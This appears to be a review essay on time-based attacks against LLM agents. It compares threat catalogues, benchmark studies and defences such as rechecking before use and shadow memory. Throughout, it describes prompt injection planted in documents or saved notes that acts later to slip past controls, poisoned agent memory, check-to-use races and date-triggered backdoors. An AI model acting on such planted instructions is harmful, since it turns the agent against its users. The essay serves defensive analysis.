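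The newest experiments on delayed attacks are more reassuring about some models. *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant* (Hossain and Haldar, 2026) reports tests in which agents carried out 15 office tasks while reading documents that contained an attacker's instructions. Three of the six attacks tried to cause harm immediately, and the other three relied on the agent saving a note and retrieving it later. Across 90 runs per model, the attacks succeeded in 50.0% of runs with GPT-4o mini and 68.9% with GPT-4o, but in only 1.1% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and none with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attacks were fixed, so the low rates don't show how the Claude models would cope with an attacker who adapted to them.

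### What the catalogues contain

STRIDE, a checklist that Microsoft engineers devised in 1999, sorts threats into six kinds: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. None is specific to time, but most time-based attacks fit one of the six. Running a false time server is spoofing, changing a clock setting is tampering, and using an approval after it has lapsed is elevation of privilege. An attack that only delays results is harder to classify, because the agent eventually receives every result unaltered.

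MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a list of software weaknesses called CWE. *CWE-362* covers race conditions, in which code needs exclusive access to a shared resource but other code can modify the resource during a "timing window". *CWE-367* covers a special case, the check-to-use gap, and its definition applies unchanged to the train fare.

The advice on finding these weaknesses applies less well to agents. MITRE rates automated code analysis as highly effective at detecting CWE-367, because in a conventional program both the check and the use are in the code. An agent chooses its checks while it runs, so its code may contain no such pair for the analysis to find.

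The best-known list of risks specific to agents is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. OWASP (2025), a non-profit organization for software security, drew it up with more than 100 contributors and still offered it as its current list in December 2026. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* gives the first four entries as hijacked goals, misused tools, abused identities and privileges, and compromised suppliers. According to PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03*, a security company's guide, the entry on identities and privileges includes check-to-use failures, in which an authorization is valid when a workflow starts but not when it finishes. This description fits a lapsed approval better than a changed fare.

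ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a concealment technique called *Delay Execution of LLM Instructions*, in which planted instructions take effect only after a later event. The delay can get them past controls that apply while the agent is reading untrusted content. The idea is older than language models, and MITRE's separate catalogue of attacks on ordinary computers includes *Delay Execution*, in which malicious software stays idle until automated analysis has ended.

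SPARTA, the Aerospace Corporation's threat catalogue for spacecraft, deals with clocks more directly than the other catalogues. Its entry on false time, reproduced in MITRE's *Time Spoof*, explains that a forged clock can reorder stored commands, defeat protection against replayed messages and make automatic routines run early or late. Another entry, Aerospace Corporation's *On-Board Values Obfuscation* (2022), covers changing the spacecraft's clock to mislead investigators, so that data sent to Earth carry plausible but wrong timestamps. Even SPARTA has no single heading for time, and it lists a changed clock twice because attackers can have two different reasons for changing it.

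### Nothing for a filter to find

The argument for a separate category has four premises. One is that time-based attacks leave content unaltered, so software that inspects content can't detect them. This is true of many attacks that use time as the means. Moafi and Vashagh's attacker influenced decisions by delaying genuine results, and a time server's reply still passes authentication if it is delayed. When a seller raises a fare at the right moment, both the old and new fares are real.

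This is less true of the other attacks. Comparing a forged clock with other clocks can expose its false value. A poisoned memory contains false text from the start, so a filter can check the text when the agent saves it. Chu cites a defence called A-MemGuard, which accepts a new memory only if several sources agree. It stopped more than 95% of attacks and reduced the system's throughput by about 15%.

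Attacks that don't involve timing can also leave content unaltered, since a thief with a stolen password sends normal requests. Unaltered content is a good reason to check the state and order of events as well as their content, but a weak reason to group all time-based attacks together.

### How far the defences overlap

A category is useful to a defender if one remedy works against most of its members. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a review of 39 papers from July 2026, offers some support for a time-based category. It traces several problems to one root cause, which is that software checks an authorization once and never rechecks it. These problems include check-to-use failures, permissions that outlast the subtask they were meant for, and tool poisoning, where an agent approves a tool's description and keeps trusting the tool. Checking again just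 before use is a candidate defence against all of them.

It could also help against poisoned memory. In Chu's example, an agent that looked up the company's actual refund policy before paying would have found that the planted rule wasn't in it.

But checking again doesn't help if the check depends on a clock that is wrong, because an expired approval will look valid both times. Checking again also doesn't remove the influence of the order in which an agent read its results, or stop a model with a backdoor from misusing current information. The first problem needs authenticated time, the second needs a controlled reading order, and the third needs trustworthy training.

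Only one of the six countermeasures in SPARTA's entry on misleading investigators concerns timekeeping. The other five (a list of approved programs, monitoring of the spacecraft's data, intrusion detection, robust fault management and a safe mode) apply to many other attacks.

The overlap in defences therefore supports a narrower category, "checked once and trusted forever". Timing hardly matters for some attacks in this category. For example, a poisoned tool can do the same damage whenever it changes its behaviour after approval.

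Chu objects more generally to grouping attacks by type. OWASP's older list for language models puts three of the attacks in the survey under "prompt injection" (using text to give a model unauthorized instructions), although they need different defences. A heading for time-based attacks would have the same fault to a greater degree.

### Missing or scattered

Current threat catalogues already cover time-based attacks, including all three roles of time, but under separate headings and mostly in lists for systems other than agents. An agent developer is unlikely to consult a catalogue for spacecraft, for example.

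Labels can also hide the part that timing plays. The July 2026 review describes a flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code, since fixed, that let a project's code run before the user agreed to trust the project. The reviewer considers this the same kind of failure as a check-to-use race, but the official vulnerability record classifies it as code injection. Anyone counting check-to-use flaws by their labels would miss it. The label isn't wrong, since untrusted code did run. A new category wouldn't settle how to label such flaws, because people would still have to choose between the cause, which involves timing, and the effect, which doesn't.

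There seems to be a gap for attacks that change only the order of results. CWE-362 requires other code to modify a shared resource, but Moafi and Vashagh's attacker modified nothing. A short new entry could fill that gap without a new category.

### What a name changes

The remaining premise is that people test for what a scheme names. *TOCTOU Race Conditions in Multi-Agent Systems* (joe-b-security, 2026) points out that OWASP's standard for verifying the security of AI systems covered the gap between approval and execution but had no requirement for agents running at the same time. A tester could therefore meet every requirement in the standard without ever running two agents together.

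In 2026, the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin introduced a category for coding agents, with Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor as targets. Contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in all three, according to the July 2026 review. But the contest also offered prizes, including $40,000 for a single flaw in Codex, and these may have done more than the new category to prompt the findings. The category also covered a kind of product, which is easier to test than a kind of attack.

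The strongest evidence against giving time-based attacks their own category is that software security already had a category for time. In 2005, Tsipenyuk, Chess and McGraw made "Time and State" one of the main groups in their classification of programming errors. MITRE's CWE still includes it, under the label *7PK*, but prohibits people from using it to classify real vulnerabilities, and CWE's maintainers have discouraged the use of such broad groups since 2019. The category's seven members include race conditions, insecure temporary files and session fixation, in which an attacker tricks someone into using a login session that the attacker already knows. A programmer who learned to prevent one of these would still not know how to prevent the others.

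That category has existed for twenty years, but it did not lead people to test agents for timing faults. The abstract of Lilienthal and Hong's 2025 study, reproduced in Schneier's *Time-of-Check Time-of-Use Attacks Against LLMs* (2025), described check-to-use gaps in agents as "largely unexplored". Agents were still fairly new then, which partly explains this. But the July 2026 review, which included a specific search for work on check-to-use gaps, had only two such papers among its 39, one by Lilienthal and Hong and one by Jiang and colleagues. The review doesn't include the 2026 studies by Xu, Zheng and colleagues, and Santos-Grueiro, so the true number is higher, though still small.

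A name for these attacks probably helps most when it comes with a specific test, such as changing a record after the agent has checked it and confirming that the write fails. Testers told only to "consider time-based attacks" still have to work out what to do.

### Time as a second axis

Chu proposes treating time as a property of every attack. Chu's survey sorts attacks first by the part of the system they affect, using seven layers from the model itself to governance, and then by how much time passes between planting the attack and the harm. Chu placed 116 papers in the resulting grid, some in more than one cell, for a total of 144 placements.

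| Time class | Gap between planting and harm | Example | Placements |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, instantaneous | None, since both occur in one model call | Ordinary prompt injection | 63 |
| T2, within a session | Ends before the session does | An instruction that alters a plan already under way | 42 |
| T3, across sessions | Spans at least two sessions | Poisoned memory | 21 |
| T4, not limited by sessions | Depends on a trigger, or has no clear start | A backdoor, or gradual drift | 18 |

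With two axes, an attack can be classified as both a memory problem and a timing problem. Defenders can also use the time class to decide how long to keep records. Software that examines one session at a time can't connect the two halves of the refund fraud, so detecting it requires an audit across sessions.

Chu found that none of the ten security benchmarks in the survey tested T3 or T4 attacks. Without such tests, nobody can tell whether a defence against slow attacks works or whether defences are improving. Chu recommends tests with at least five session changes between when an attack is planted and when it causes harm.

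*Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports progress on attacks within a session. Its system, ShadowMem, keeps a separate record of anything in the run that might matter for security and judges each action against it. Against an attack that spreads its harm over a series of innocent-looking tool calls, ShadowMem cut the success rate from 100% to 8.3%, while the agent still completed 94.4% of legitimate tasks. The tests excluded poisoned memory and drifting goals, so the slower classes of attack remain largely untested.

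Some of Chu's other findings are less well supported. Chu emphasizes that only 9 of the 144 placements are slow attacks on the top three layers, which cover suppliers, governance and coordination between agents. Those layers have 38 placements, and the two slow classes have 39. If layer and speed were unrelated, about 10 placements would be in both groups. The number is therefore low because relatively few placements are in either group, and it is not a sign that researchers have especially neglected the combination.

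Chu also reports that seven of the grid's 28 cells have no defences and that three of those seven contain documented attacks. But the survey's table shows papers in six of the seven, including work on backdoors. The survey gives the number of defence papers as 18 in one place and 15 in another.

One person sorted all the papers, and Chu acknowledges that no one checked the sorting independently and that any cell could be off by at least one. That matters because many cells contain three papers or fewer. Of the 44 papers from 2025 and 2026, 26 were included because they addressed thinly covered areas, so the slow classes probably look better covered than they are. The finding about benchmarks is more reliable because it is fairly easy to tell whether a test spans more than one session.

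The bigger limitation is that the axis measures only concealment. A fare that rises seconds before a click would fall into one of the two fast classes, along with ordinary prompt injection. Chu's grid would give a team good reason to test for poisoned memory, but no reason to test for a race condition or a forged clock.

### Many steps, short path

If a planted instruction is dangerous even after a long delay, counting the steps since the agent read it could give a false sense of safety. Hossain and Haldar tested this by measuring two distances between an untrusted document and a sensitive action, such as sending an email. The sequence distance D_T is the number of steps between them. The influence distance D_I is the length of the shortest path when the software can also follow recorded links, for instance from saving a note to retrieving it. The difference is the structural gap,

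G = D_T − D_I.

If an agent saves a note at step 6 and retrieves it at step 24, the two events are directly linked even though they are 18 steps apart. In one run of 26 events, the attacker's instruction came 16 steps before the email but was only five links away from it.

The researchers compared the distances in the office tasks with those in a set of banking tasks. These figures exclude links between a tool call and its own result, which arguably form a single event.

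| | Office tasks | Banking tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of untrusted source and sensitive action | 454 | 231 |
| Median sequence distance | 23 | 5 |
| Pairs with a shorter path through recorded links | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| Median gap | 3 | 0 |

A short run leaves little room for a shortcut, which explains much of the difference. Including the omitted links raises the office figure to 96.9% and the median gap to 9.

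Hossain and Haldar then examined whether distance predicted an attack's success in the 274 pairs from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. With the gap held constant, each additional step lowered the odds of success by about 10%, so distance seemed to offer some protection. But at equal distances, the odds were 3.2 times as high for attacks that used a saved note as for immediate ones. About eleven extra steps would cancel that advantage. The size of the gap had no statistically clear effect. These estimates are less certain than they look, because the 274 pairs come from at most 180 runs, and pairs from the same run share an outcome.

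An attack can fail even when a short path exists. With the omitted links included, every pair from the two Claude models had a shortcut, yet the attacks almost never succeeded. A recorded path shows that the instruction could have reached the action, but doesn't prove that the model followed it.

This limits the use of influence distance as a defence. The researchers simulated a gate that blocks sensitive actions too close to untrusted content. With a limit of two links, it blocked five more attacks than a gate that counted steps, without blocking any more legitimate actions, but a difference that small could be due to chance. With a limit of ten, it blocked an additional 71 of 201 attacks (35%) but also 34 of 73 legitimate actions (47%).

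Both distances count events rather than time, much like Lamport's logical clocks. All the tests also took place within single runs, so they don't fill Chu's gap in testing across sessions.

### Old faults in a new setting

The rival view is that agents need no new category because these faults are already familiar from other software. joe-b-security describes races between agents as the same vulnerabilities that operating systems have had for decades. Much of the evidence supports this view. Version checks, atomic writes and fencing tokens all predate language models, and they work for agents when the surrounding software enforces them. Even the influence of arrival order has a precedent in parallel computing, where messages can race, and malicious software that waits before acting existed before agents did.

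The faults are now easier to exploit because the gaps are longer, and harder to find because the checks don't appear in the agent's code. A note in the agent's memory can also work as an instruction, since the model receives instructions and information as the same kind of text. The old names still describe these faults well enough, but testers need new methods to find them.

### Control over timing

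Another option is to record how much control each attacker has over timing. Chu's threat model describes attackers by their position, knowledge, goal and persistence, none of which captures this control, even though it can determine whether a defence works. The last-moment checks described earlier stopped nearly every attempt by an attacker who couldn't observe the agent, but none of the dangerous changes that Zheng and colleagues forced into the remaining gap between check and use. A category for time-based attacks would not separate these two cases, because both are check-to-use failures.

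For the ticket agent, such a record might look like this:

| Who | Control over timing | What follows for the defender |
|---|---|---|
| The seller | Can detect when the agent reads the page and change the fare immediately | A second look isn't enough, so the bank should enforce the €80 limit |
| A network operator | Can delay replies but not forge them | The order in which replies arrive shouldn't affect the choice of train |
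| The author of an email the agent reads | Can plant text but not choose when the agent recalls it | Each saved note needs a record of its source |
| An administrator of the agent's machine | Can set the clock | Another machine should check expiry times |

This adds one column to a team's current threat model, and the team can still use the existing names for the faults. It also separates attackers who call for different defences, which a heading for time would not. Nobody appears to have tested whether teams that fill in such a column find more faults.

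The column works poorly for backdoors because someone who trains a date trigger into a model needs no control over anything afterwards, and may have none. A threat model would have to cover that person under suppliers, along with anyone else who could tamper with the model before the agent's developer receives it.
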